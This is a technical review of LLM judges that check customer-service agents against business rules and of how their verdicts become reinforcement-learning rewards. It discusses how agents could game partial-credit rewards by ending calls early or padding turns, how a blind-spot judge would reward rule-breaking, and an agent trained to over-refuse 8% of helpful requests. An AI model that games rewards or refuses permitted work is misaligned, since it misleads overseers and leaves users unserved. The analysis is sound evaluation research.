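CompliBench has a definite answer for every turn, but human reviewers often disagree about whether an agent complied. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and, with a colleague, independently labelled 120 of the 2,160 dialogues. They agreed on whether the agent had complied with the rules in only 65.0% of cases. They then met and narrowed the criterion to whether the final state complied, ignoring missteps that the agent had corrected. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but Cohen's kappa stayed at about 0.31, because both reviewers now answered "compliant" more often and would have agreed more by chance.

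Im tested four automatic evaluators against the final labels, which the two reviewers settled by discussion. The evaluators were τ²-bench's own outcome score, a GPT-4.1-mini judge given the rules, the same judge without the rules, and a check of whether the agent changed the database when it should have. After weighting to represent all the dialogues, they matched the compliance labels in 59.5% to 67.2% of cases. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched 68.8%.

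That baseline never catches a violation, so it would be useless as a judge, and the margins of error are too wide to show that it is better than the others. The comparison is also an imprecise test of compliance judging, because each model gave one overall pass or fail, which Im compared with separate labels for task success, compliance and whether the agent was right to change the database. A judge that checks the guidelines turn by turn might do better, but it would be hard to tell when reviewers disagree this much.

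Part of the disagreement comes from the rules themselves. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 places in the same airline and retail rules where a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, customers with basic economy tickets may not change flights, but they may upgrade to a cabin that allows changes. The rules don't specify whether an agent may upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The maintainers of a later version, τ³-bench, allowed this in one task and refused it in another. A judge given only the rules has no way to determine which answer the maintainers chose for each task.

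Synthetic labels avoid this problem because they depend on which rule the agent was given, so nobody has to interpret the finished dialogue. If an unaltered rule has two reasonable readings, the turn is labeled compliant whichever reading the agent followed, and a judge that prefers the other reading is marked wrong. A judge's score could therefore differ considerably from how often it would agree with a company's compliance staff.

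Some labels are also questionable because one breach affects later turns. In a healthcare dialogue, the agent followed an altered rule and told the caller that all upload links would arrive through the current call. It later promised a link to "this call channel", although the guideline says the link goes to the contact channel the caller selected. GPT-5 flagged the later turn. Yang and colleagues count this flag as an error because the earlier step had already fixed the channel, but GPT-5 had only the original rulebook, under which the caller should have been able to choose. They similarly attribute another 19 errors to GPT-5 failing to account for earlier changes to the guidelines.

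### Later models can be too strict

One of Im's judges was GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger and more recent model than GPT-5. In 11 of the labelled dialogues, the agent made a database change that the rules prohibited, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. Without the rulebook, Sol passed 6 of these and failed 11 of the 55 dialogues that the reviewers considered correct in every respect. With the rulebook, it caught all 11 prohibited changes but also failed 40 of the 55 correct dialogues. GPT-4.1-mini, with the same rulebook, passed all 11 dialogues with prohibited changes and all 55 correct ones.

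Sol may have been right about some of the 40. The reviewers judged compliance by the final state, which, like an outcome score, can miss a skipped confirmation. Im doesn't report how many of Sol's objections were about skipped confirmations.

*PROBE* (2026), a study of compliance in agents that use tools, provides a closer comparison because two of its authors and the judge assessed the same individual rules. Across 207 judgments, the judge found violations in 77% and the human reviewers in 20%. The judge caught 38 of the reviewers' 42 violations but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases they considered compliant, so they agreed with only 24% of its flags. On one rule that the researchers classed as critical, they agreed with none. The sample covers only four rules, which the researchers had assigned to a judge instead of code, and they acknowledge that such rules are partly subjective.

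*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found the same pattern with even newer models, although its task was to find mistakes in an agent's work, not breaches of guidelines. Two GPT-6 judges each missed the mistake in 1 of 60 failed runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for OpenAI's o3. But the GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in all 10 successful runs, while the older models did so in 3. Ten runs is a small sample, and a successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later corrected. Still, a company that replaces its judge with a newer model should measure the false-flag rate again, because a higher detection rate may only mean that the new judge flags more runs overall.

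## Does a trained judge work in domains and under rules it has not seen?

Suppose a hospital wants to use the judge that Yang and colleagues trained on airline calls. Four things would change. The rules would be new, since no airline rule covers where to send a link for uploading medical documents. The business domain would be new, with its own vocabulary and reasons for calling. The dialogues would come from real patients talking to the hospital's agent rather than from two language models talking to each other. The agent might also break rules in ways the synthetic training data doesn't include, such as doing two steps in the wrong order. A judge may handle one of these changes and fail at another, and most tests cover only one or two of them.

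### From airline calls to healthcare and insurance

Yang and colleagues tested their airline-trained judge on 111 healthcare dialogues and 122 insurance dialogues. These are the percentages of dialogues that each judge got fully right, with the airline scores for comparison:

| Judge | Airline | Healthcare | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on airline data | 51.47 | 45.72 | 39.37 |
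| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 1.22 | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5 | 47.26 | 28.44 | 30.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.09 | 57.11 | 51.30 |

The judge kept most of what it gained from fine-tuning. Its detection rate was 88.5% on airline dialogues, 88.7% in healthcare and 86.6% in insurance, and its accuracy on compliant turns varied by less than two points. Part of the drop in fully correct dialogues occurs because dialogues in the new domains are longer, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Airline dialogues average 14.9 turns, healthcare 16.7 and insurance 17.7. With the same error rate per turn as on airline dialogues, the judge would have got about 47.5% of the healthcare dialogues and 45.4% of the insurance dialogues fully right. Length therefore accounts for most of the drop in healthcare and about half of it in insurance. Each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the rest could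 be chance.

The small judge compares less favourably with Gemini, which it led by 2.4 points on airline dialogues but trailed by more than 11 in both new domains. GPT-5 did much worse outside the airline domain while Gemini did better, so their scores don't show whether healthcare and insurance are harder. The small judge's 17-point lead over GPT-5 in healthcare results from GPT-5's drop, since the small judge's own score also fell.

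These tests change little besides the subject matter. The healthcare and insurance dialogues came from the same pipeline as the training data, with the same rulebook format and method of producing violations. Some of the rules may not have been new either, because universal rules barely differ between businesses. For example, a rule to transfer callers who ask for a human would suit any contact centre.

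The judge could also be relying on wording that altered rules produce in the agent's replies. For example, the healthcare agent that promised upload links through the current call said they would arrive "exclusively" that way. A judge might learn that needless restrictions like this one often accompany violations, and that shortcut would work equally well in all three domains. There is no evidence that the judge learned it, but the healthcare and insurance scores can't rule it out.

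The airline score is also an imperfect baseline. Yang and colleagues describe the test conversations as unseen, but they don't report holding back any airline rules. With 1,400 training instances for 30 airline workflows, or about 47 per workflow if evenly spread, the judge may have trained on most of the workflows in the airline test. If so, the drop reflects new rules as well as a new domain, which makes its small size more encouraging.

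### Held-out websites

A larger test of unseen domains involves web agents, which complete tasks by clicking and typing on websites. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called PolicyGuard-4B to decide whether an agent's actions break a given rule. An early version appeared in October 2025. This work is separate from the *PolicyGuard* paper on airline bookings.

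Wen and colleagues started from 733 recordings of one agent working on five test websites: a forum, a map service, a code-hosting site, a shop and the shop's administration pages. They turned each recording into a list of steps, such as clicking the "My Account" link. GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each recording, for example that the agent must not click "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. The researchers removed duplicates and vague rules, then paired the remaining 2,195 rules with recordings from the same website. Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, labelled the pairs by imitating human annotators, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. The final set contains 59,997 pairs, of which 42.4% are violations.

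To test the judge on unseen domains, the researchers trained it on four websites and tested it on the fifth, holding out each website in turn. Every rule belongs to one website, so the rules in each test were also new to the judge. Its accuracy on the held-out websites averaged 90.8%, with a low of 90.2%, compared with 93.3% on the websites it was trained on. PolicyGuard-4B, trained on all five websites, scored slightly lower on the main test (90.1%), so the tests probably differ in difficulty.

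A loss of 2.5 points is small, but an "unseen domain" here is another website visited by the same agent. The recordings have the same format, GPT-4o wrote the rules and the same model supplied most of the labels. People who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with 89.8% of the original labels, so PolicyGuard-4B matches the labels about as often as people do. Some of what it carries over to a new website may be the labelling model's biases.

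About 90% of the judge's errors on the main test were missed violations. If violations are as common in that test as in the full set, the judge catches about 81% of them and has a false-flag rate of about 1.5%. It often missed cases where the agent had left out a final confirmation, much like the missing transfer in the wheelchair call.

A judge that scores each turn as it happens must also assess unfinished work. Wen and colleagues cut recordings with violations down to their first one to five steps and relabelled them. PolicyGuard-4B was 91.0% accurate after one step and 81.9% after five. The researchers suggest that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading. But an agent has rarely broken a rule after one step, so a judge could usually be correct by answering "no violation". Llama-3.2-3B, a weak general model that misses most violations in complete recordings, scored 90.9%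 after one step but only 56.9% after five. PolicyGuard-4B's five-step score is therefore better evidence than its one-step score that it can judge incomplete work.

### Rules supplied by the user

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained judges to apply whatever rules a user supplies with the dialogue. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined and paraphrased these into 40,000 rulebooks. Language models then wrote the training dialogues, and GPT-4o labelled them one rule at a time, which is easier than judging a whole rulebook.

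The test set, DynaBench, contains 543 examples, and none of its rules appear in the training data. For each example, a person described how the agent would break or follow the rules before a language model helped write the dialogue. In one example, a gym's agent must not reveal members' appointment times. A user asks for slots before noon if a certain member has a session on August 14, and for slots after noon otherwise. The agent offers two afternoon slots, which reveals that the member has no session that day. In another example, the rules forbid discussing tax-haven topics such as shell companies, and the agent recommends a Cayman Islands firm that sells seashells. This reply complies with the rules, although its wording looks suspicious.

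Hoover and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1, its base model Qwen3-8B scored 60.7, and GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1. LlamaGuard 3, a guard built around fixed safety categories, scored 13.1.

Training on a wide range of rules seems to help. Qwen3-4B's score on DynaBench rose from 26.7 to 33.3 when it was trained only on safety data, and from 26.7 to 75.4 when it was trained only on DynaGuard's business rules. The business rules also raised its score from 41.0 to 68.0 on WildGuard, a safety test whose categories were missing from that training. A version trained on verdicts without reasoning scored about the same on DynaBench, at 75.9, but only 53.2 on WildGuard. Written reasoning may therefore help a judge in unfamiliar domains, although the version with reasoning also had a round of reinforcement learning.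 CompliBench's judge also learns from written reasoning, but only about airline rules.

Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard on IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can check. They treated the instructions as rules and had another model, Ministral-8B, use DynaGuard's explanations to rewrite any answer it flagged. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Replacing DynaGuard with any of three safety guards brought no improvement. The result is encouraging for rules from another source, but it measures the accuracy of the rewritten answers, not of DynaGuard's verdicts.

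DynaGuard's errors depend much more on the type of rule than on the industry. The 8B model was wrong on 1.4% of test examples with industry-specific rules, but on 53.4% of those that required counting, 60.7% with multi-clause rules and 73.4% that required factual knowledge. The wheelchair rule also has multiple clauses.

The researchers chose 16 such difficulties for the test and did not organise the training data around them. Of these tests, DynaBench therefore comes closest to measuring how a judge handles violations that the training data did not deliberately include. The error rates are rough because each difficulty has only about 34 examples on average, but a judge that handles a new industry well can clearly still fail on a particular kind of rule.

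### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A high score on new rules doesn't prove that the judge applies them. Many rulebooks forbid similar things, so a judge can often be right by flagging whatever looks improper. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by removing the rule that the agent had broken and keeping the others. In the gym dialogue, deleting the rule about appointment times would change the correct verdict from violation to compliant, because the agent's reply would no longer break any rule.

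With the relevant rule removed, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to compliant in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons in writing first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B did so in just 36%, although it was the only one of the three trained to judge compliance with supplied rules. When Li and colleagues removed the whole rulebook, all three models judged nearly every dialogue compliant. DynaGuard therefore often flagged a dialogue without the relevant rule, as long as it had other rules.

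Some of its remaining flags may be defensible, because the rulebooks in DynaBench average 13.8 rules and a strict reader might find that the agent had broken one of the others too. Li and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the changed answers by hand.

The test also favours lenient judges, because the correct verdict after the removal is always "compliant". This probably helps untuned Qwen3-4B, which rarely flags anything. In a second version of DynaBench, Li and colleagues shuffled the rules in half the examples and removed the broken rules from 30% of those with violations. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, because this version contains more compliant examples. With written reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell slightly, from 67.4% to 65.0%. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5%, and its F1 from 69.9 to 53.2. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is the more useful comparison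 for DynaGuard, because it flags far more violations than plain Qwen3-4B and still usually changes its verdict when the broken rule is removed.

The order of the rules also affects DynaGuard's accuracy. On a separate safety benchmark, reordering them cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with written reasoning stayed at about 77%.

Li and colleagues' own judge, LPG-4B, scored 73.9% on the original DynaBench and 72.2% on the altered version. It must name the rule behind each violation, and each training example comes with freshly sampled and shuffled rules so that it can't rely on a familiar list. But the researchers designed the judge and the altered benchmark to address the same weaknesses, and they don't report how often LPG-4B changes its verdict in the simpler rule-removal test.

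This weakness would matter for a reward model whenever a company relaxes a rule, because training might keep discouraging behaviour that the company now allows. Yang and colleagues have not tested their judge for this, but they could do so with the altered rulebooks they already have. When an altered rulebook replaces the original, the judge should change its verdict on each synthetic violation to compliant.

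### Dialogues from a different source

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-4B on each other's benchmarks. They also used ATBench, a collection of long records of agents using tools, with labels for general safety. The scores are F1:

| Judge | Web-agent actions | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.59 | 72.00 | 7.05 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.25 | 75.50 | 60.47 |
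| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.78 | 74.93 | 66.40 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that flags everything can also get a respectable F1. On the web-agent data, where 42.4% of the pairs are violations, such a judge would score 59.6, slightly more than DynaGuard-4B. On DynaBench it would score about 66 at most, judging by the class balance implied by Li and colleagues' results. PolicyGuard-4B scored 72.0 there, which shows only modest transfer from lists of web actions to business chats. On ATBench, PolicyGuard-4B missed nearly all the unsafe cases, although that benchmark tests general safety rather than a company's own rules.

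The results for DynaGuard-4B also conflict. Li and colleagues measured its F1 at 77.0 on the same web-agent benchmark, almost 18 points higher than the other paper's score. Different prompts or examples may explain the gap, but neither paper discusses it. A company can't assume a published score will hold in its own setup.

Pham and colleagues tried to make a judge, UniGuard-0.6B, less dependent on the format of its input. They presented each of 1,000 safety cases as a user request, a reply, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They then trained the model partly by pulling its internal representations of the same case closer together. Its score on the web-agent data rose from 4.3 to 64.8, but only to 37.6 without that part of the training. The full version scores only about five points higher than a judge that flags everything.

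A judge's confidence can also become unreliable when the data comes from a different source. Pham and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with how often it was right. For DynaGuard-4B, the average gap was 19 percentage points on DynaBench and 46 on the web-agent data. If the reward depends on confidence, as in Wang and colleagues' log-probability formula, a confident mistake can produce as large a reward as a confident correct verdict.

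There is also a little evidence from a running agent. Wen and colleagues used PolicyGuard-4B to check a web agent's actions before they took effect, and it blocked 72% of those that broke a rule. The share of tasks the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the improvement may be only three tasks.

### Real customers

None of these studies tested a trained judge on human-labelled dialogues with real customers. CompliBench's callers are simulated. Real callers interrupt, change the subject and answer questions the agent hasn't asked yet, and the judge's accuracy on such calls is unknown.

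Real violations may also differ from those in CompliBench, where the agent breaks a rule because it was instructed to. A deployed agent may instead forget a step, follow a rule only partly or do things in the wrong order. The CompliBench recipe alters rules one at a time and never deliberately changes their order, yet Kang and colleagues found that more than half of the telecom rules in τ²-bench require steps to be done in a set order. DynaBench covers a wider range of difficulties, but its violations were also planned in advance.

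A company could test a judge on its own transcripts, but it would need a lot of them. Estimating the detection rate to within about five points takes roughly 150 real violations. If 2% of turns contain one, reviewers would have to read about 7,500 turns, or 450 dialogues of the average length in CompliBench. They would need to choose the dialogues at random, because a sample of those the judge had flagged would leave out many of the violations it misses. The company could then rerun the judge without the rules that were broken, which would show at little extra cost whether its verdicts depend on them. The results would apply to the agent as it behaved in those transcripts, and reinforcement learning would then change its behavior.

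## How are a judge's verdicts turned into a training signal?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each rollout, but a judge like the one Yang and colleagues trained outputs a guideline, a verdict and some reasoning as text for each agent turn. How a company converts that text into a score affects what the agent learns and how much damage the judge's mistakes do.

### From text to a number

NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the company's reinforcement-learning software, shows the simplest way to turn a verdict into a reward. Its example trains a model to stop refusing harmless requests. When a rollout ends, the software sends the answer to the judge and searches the judge's reply for one of two fixed labels. The reward is 1 if the label marks the answer as helpful and 0 if it marks a refusal. If the software finds neither label, or the call to the judge fails, the reward is 0.5.

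That fallback keeps training running, but it is risky when training an agent to follow guidelines. A rollout that violates a guideline would earn 0 if the judge caught the violation, but 0.5 if the dialogue was too confusing for the judge to reach a verdict. Dropping unjudged rollouts from the group would be safer.

The reward can also use the judge's probability of Yes, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, which helps when all the verdicts in a group agree. If the judge answers No to all four rollouts, yes/no rewards are identical and give GRPO no training signal, while the probabilities usually differ a little. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. With probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, the last rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the judge had passed it and failed the others.

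In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that version, the last rollout's advantage would be only 0.0075.

### Scoring turns or whole dialogues

Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge flags agent turn $i$ and 0 otherwise, in a dialogue with $N$ agent turns. The reward can count the violations, measure the share of compliant turns, or require a perfect dialogue:

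$$R_{\text{count}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad R_{\text{share}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - v_i).$$

*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in regulated customer service, uses the all-or-nothing rule. A dialogue fails on process if a coded check or the judge finds any breach, however minor. This is reasonable for an audit but makes a poor reward early in training. If an agent avoids violations in 10% of its rollouts, 43% of groups of eight will have no passing rollout, and the agent learns nothing from them. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps partial credit for this reason, since GRPO needs rewards that differ whenever the answers differ in quality.

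Agents can also exploit partial credit. If each violation reduces the reward, an agent can gain by ending calls early, because a short dialogue has fewer chances to go wrong. If the reward is the share of compliant turns, an agent can gain by adding harmless turns, because one violation lowers the reward by 0.1 in a dialogue of 10 turns but only 0.05 in a dialogue of 20.

None of these formulas distinguishes a missing word of sympathy from a skipped identity check. Stoianov and colleagues therefore weight violations by seriousness. Support-quality staff commented on 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes/no checks. They kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers and significantly fewer of the human operators' replies. A check that flags experienced operators as often as the agent is probably too strict, or concerns something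 the company tolerates. Any company with old transcripts could filter its checks this way.

A judge that labels individual turns also makes a finer reward possible. Each turn could earn its own $1 - v_i$, so that training discourages only the offending turn. But GRPO compares attempts at the same situation, and by the sixth turn the agent may be taking a payment in one rollout while still checking the caller's identity in another. The flagged turn may also not be the cause of the problem, as when an agent can't confirm a booking reference because it didn't ask for one earlier.

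Stoianov and colleagues avoid this by training on one reply at a time. The agent receives a real conversation up to the customer's latest message, looks up what it needs and writes a reply. It does this eight times, and the replies can be compared fairly because they all answer the same message. The drawback is that the agent gets no feedback on how its reply affects the rest of the conversation.

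### Combining compliance with task success

An agent that does nothing breaks few rules, so the reward also has to include task success. Suppose that success $S$ and compliance $C$ are each either 0 or 1. Four ways of combining them give these rewards:

| Outcome | $S + C$ | $S \times C$ | $S(0.4 + 0.6C)$ | $S - 10(1 - C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, compliant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task done, violation | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −9 |
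| Task not done, compliant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task not done, violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Adding the task-completion and rule-compliance scores gives the same reward for doing nothing as for completing the task by breaking a rule. Multiplying them removes the reward for doing nothing, but it also removes the reward for following the rules on tasks the agent can't complete.

In Stoianov and colleagues' method, the judge gives each answer a compliance score $g$ between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the rest of the reward by $0.4 + 0.6g$. An answer that breaks the rules keeps at least 40% of its reward, so it can still score higher than a compliant answer that serves the customer poorly. *GroundEval* (2026) multiplies an agent's score by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the violation rate, so the score can fall to zero, but it uses this only for evaluation.

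In a later version, Stoianov and colleagues replaced $g$ with $1 - v$, where $v$ is the total weight of the violations, capped at 1. The most serious violations weigh 0.5 each, so one cuts the multiplier to 0.7 and two cut it to 0.4, its minimum. With this change, the share of answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. The new penalty also covered failures to address the customer's request, so the weights may not explain the whole drop. GPT-5.5 was also both the training judge and the evaluator.

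*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) subtracts a large penalty instead. The agent, an assistant for financial advisers, earns up to 1 point each for format, correct tool use and efficiency, and loses 10 for any compliance violation. An otherwise perfect answer that breaks a rule therefore scores −7, below any compliant answer. Liu says a penalty of 5 was too small and 20 brought no further gain, but gives no figures.

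The ranking can't explain why a penalty of 5 was too small, since a perfect answer with a violation would already score −2, and GRPO's formula doesn't easily explain it either. Suppose a group has one rollout that is perfect except for a violation, four compliant rollouts that score 3 and three that score 2. The violating rollout's advantage is −2.53 with a penalty of 5, −2.62 with 10 and −2.64 with 20. It barely changes because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation, which cancels most of the penalty's effect.

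The penalty changes how training treats the other rollouts. If the violating rollout had complied and scored 3, the rollouts that scored 2 would have had an advantage of −1.29. With the violation and a penalty of 10, their advantage is +0.20, so training encourages mediocre rollouts because another rollout in the group scored worse.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this interference by normalising each part of the reward separately within the group before adding them up. In the example, the mediocre rollouts would then get −0.91, before a final rescaling across the batch. *ADAGUARD* uses the method to train a judge, but it would work the same way for an agent.

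Any of these formulas must also count a required transfer as a success. Stoianov and colleagues' reward credits a transfer only if the customer seems to have asked for a person, or if the request needed no documents and none of the group's rollouts looked up customer data. In the wheelchair call, a single rollout that opened the caller's booking could therefore reduce the reward for the correct transfer to zero.

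### What random errors do

Suppose an agent turn has probability $p$ of breaking a guideline. The judge flags a violation with probability $t$, its detection rate, and a compliant turn with probability $f$, its false-flag rate. The chance of a flag is then

$$pt + (1-p)f = f + (t-f)p.$$

If one way of handling a call breaks the rule with probability $p_a$ and another with probability $p_b$, their expected flag rates differ by $(t-f)(p_a - p_b)$. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant term $f$. The judge's errors therefore multiply the signal by $t - f$, which shrinks it but doesn't change its direction as long as $t$ is greater than $f$.

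This assumes that the judge's chance of missing a violation and its chance of wrongly flagging a compliant turn don't depend on what the agent wrote. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for checkers that mark answers right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues' healthcare results give a lower bound on this factor for their fine-tuned judge, though they don't calculate it themselves. The judge caught 88.7% of violations, so $t$ is 0.887. It gave the right guideline and verdict on 87.1% of compliant turns, so $f$ is at most 0.129. The factor is therefore at least about 0.76.

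Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal further, because false flags add to the spread of the rewards. In a large group with one verdict per rollout and $f$ at its upper bound, if 25% of the rollouts contain a violation, the gap between the average advantages of compliant and violating rollouts is about 70% of what perfect verdicts would give. If only 2% do, the figure is about 30%, so the same judge becomes less useful as the agent improves.

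Experiments in mathematics suggest that training can work despite a lot of random error in the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces the factor to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths test, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, so a positive factor doesn't guarantee that training will work.

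A company that knows its judge's true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$ can correct each flag by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $t - f$. Applying this correction to the raw rewards has no effect in GRPO, because the normalisation removes any constant shift or change of scale. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalised advantages.

### Why all-or-nothing scoring is fragile

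When a single flag fails a whole dialogue, small error rates matter much more. A healthcare dialogue in CompliBench has 16.7 turns on average. If the agent complies on every turn, the judge wrongly flags 12.9% of them and its errors are independent, the dialogue escapes every false flag with probability

$$0.871^{16.7} \approx 0.10.$$

Nine in ten perfect dialogues would then earn nothing.

The errors are clearly not independent, however. An average healthcare dialogue has 12.5 compliant turns and 4.2 violations, so independent errors would leave at most

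$$0.871^{12.5} \times 0.887^{4.2} \approx 0.11$$

of the dialogues fully correct. This is an upper limit because a fully correct dialogue also needs the right guideline on every violating turn, which the detection rate ignores. Yang and colleagues observed 45.72%. The calculation treats every dialogue as average, but differences in length can't account for such a large gap when no dialogue exceeds 20 turns.

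The judge's errors therefore cluster in certain dialogues. A fully compliant dialogue probably gets no false flags much more often than 10% of the time, since at least 45.72% of the test dialogues had none on their compliant turns. All-or-nothing scoring is still harsh, but less so than it would be if the errors were independent.

Whether clustered judge errors help or harm training depends on their cause. Suppose the judge misreads a rule and flags one compliant turn in all eight rollouts of a call. If the reward counts violations, the mistake lowers all eight rewards by the same amount and cancels out. All-or-nothing scoring gives every rollout zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi report that maths checkers' mistakes are often shared within a group, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts, although hard questions may explain part of this. Errors that depend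 on how the agent behaves can instead change what it learns.

### When the judge always misses one kind of violation

The table compares four rollouts of the wheelchair call. Rollout A transfers the caller and follows every rule. B transfers but skips an identity check. C transfers but skips both the identity check and a required confirmation. D never transfers and uses four turns to collect details for the claim, and each of those turns breaks the transfer rule. The reward is minus the number of turns the judge flags. The last two columns show what happens if the judge, like GPT-5, always accepts a claims intake in place of a transfer.

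| Rollout | Violations | Advantage, perfect judge | Violations flagged | Advantage, faulty judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfers correctly | 0 | +1.18 | 0 | +0.90 |
| B: skips one step, then transfers | 1 | +0.51 | 1 | −0.30 |
| C: skips two steps, then transfers | 2 | −0.17 | 2 | −1.51 |
| D: handles the claim itself | 4 | −1.52 | 0 | +0.90 |

With a perfect judge, the mean reward is −1.75 and the standard deviation is 1.48, so training discourages rollout D most strongly. With the faulty judge, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Training now encourages D as much as A and discourages B, in which the agent made the required transfer and had only one lapse.

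A high average detection rate doesn't rule this out. A judge could catch 88.7% of violations by detecting every kind except one that makes up about a ninth of the test. If training then makes that kind more common, the detection rate on the agent's own violations falls. Once the missed kind made up more than 87% of the agent's violations, the detection rate would be below the false-flag rate, $f$ = 0.129, and the judge would be more likely to flag a compliant turn than a violation.

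### Pairs for DPO

The simplest preference pair for DPO consists of a dialogue without violations and one with violations. But the loss depends on the probability of the entire worse dialogue, so training can also make the compliant turns in that dialogue less likely.

If the judge labels individual turns, the program can narrow the comparison to single replies. It cuts the dialogue at the first violation and pairs the violating reply with a compliant reply to the same conversation. In the wheelchair call, for example, the compliant reply could be a transfer.

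The compliant reply usually has to be a new sample, because two complete rollouts rarely share the same history. Yang and colleagues' adversarial filter already produces such pairs, though a company would need to remove any in which the altered rule caused no violation.

A judge's errors do less harm here in one respect, because they produce ties more often than reversed pairs. Given one compliant reply and one violating reply, a judge with the healthcare error rates would order them correctly 77% of the time, reverse them 1.5% of the time and give both the same verdict otherwise. If the program discards the ties, 98% of the remaining pairs would be in the right order. These figures assume that $f$ is at its upper bound and that the errors on the two replies are independent.

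However, the judge would flag exactly one of two compliant replies 22% of the time, creating a pair with no real difference in compliance. If only 2% of replies broke a rule and the program paired replies at random, these false pairs would outnumber the correct pairs by about seven to one.

The choice of pairs can also make the agent too cautious. Liu had the agent write four to six answers to each of 2,500 compliance-sensitive questions, and compliance officers chose between them, giving 2,038 pairs. After training on these, the agent refused 8% of the time when it should have helped. Liu added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer beat an overcautious one and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, and the rate fell to 1.5%.

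### The cost of judging

GRPO needs a verdict on every rollout. Stoianov and colleagues trained for 40 steps with 256 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, so GPT-5.5 had to assess 81,920 rollouts. Checking each rule in a separate call multiplies the number of calls by the number of rules, so ten rules would require 819,200 calls.

Comparing rollouts in pairs requires even more judge calls. A group of $G$ rollouts contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, or 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, and checking for this by swapping the order doubles the number of comparisons. Doing this throughout Stoianov and colleagues' training run would require 573,440 comparisons.

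They avoided this by giving the judge all eight rollouts in one prompt, which takes 10,240 calls for each criterion. This is practical for single replies, but with full dialogues of CompliBench's average length, one prompt would contain about 133 agent turns.

Smaller groups use less compute, but Liu found that groups of 4 gave unstable advantages and that groups of 16 were little better than groups of 8.

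Judges take longer and use more tokens when they write out their reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues' judge, which checks users' messages against a list of rules, used 1,069 tokens and 11.6 seconds per example when it reasoned about every rule, compared with 116 tokens and 2.6 seconds without reasoning. Its F1 on unfamiliar rules was 88.2 with reasoning and 86.6 without. It also scored 88.2 when it reasoned only about rules it classified as difficult, using 669 tokens per example. Over 81,920 rollouts, reasoning about every rule would add about 78 million tokens compared with no reasoning.

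NVIDIA warns that too many simultaneous calls can overload the judge's server and cause timeouts. With a fallback reward of 0.5, violations would receive that reward whenever the judge's call timed out. NVIDIA recommends using code instead of a judge for any check that code can perform, which also reduces the server's load. Liu's checker first searches for forbidden phrases, such as guaranteed returns, and then uses a small classifier for less obvious cases.

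DPO usually needs far fewer verdicts. A judge in place of Liu's compliance officers would have had 10,000 to 15,000 answers to assess.

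## Do agents trained on compliance verdicts follow their guidelines better?

They probably do, but no published study appears to have rewarded an agent for following guidelines using a judge fine-tuned on synthetic violations, like the one Yang and colleagues built. CompliBench did not train any agents. A direct test would train the same agent with and without the judge's verdicts in the reward, then have people or a reference judge count the violations in both agents' dialogues.

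The closest experiments all differ from that design. Some use a general language model as the judge, one uses a small classifier followed by human labels, and others use a program instead of a judge.

### Rewards from a general judge

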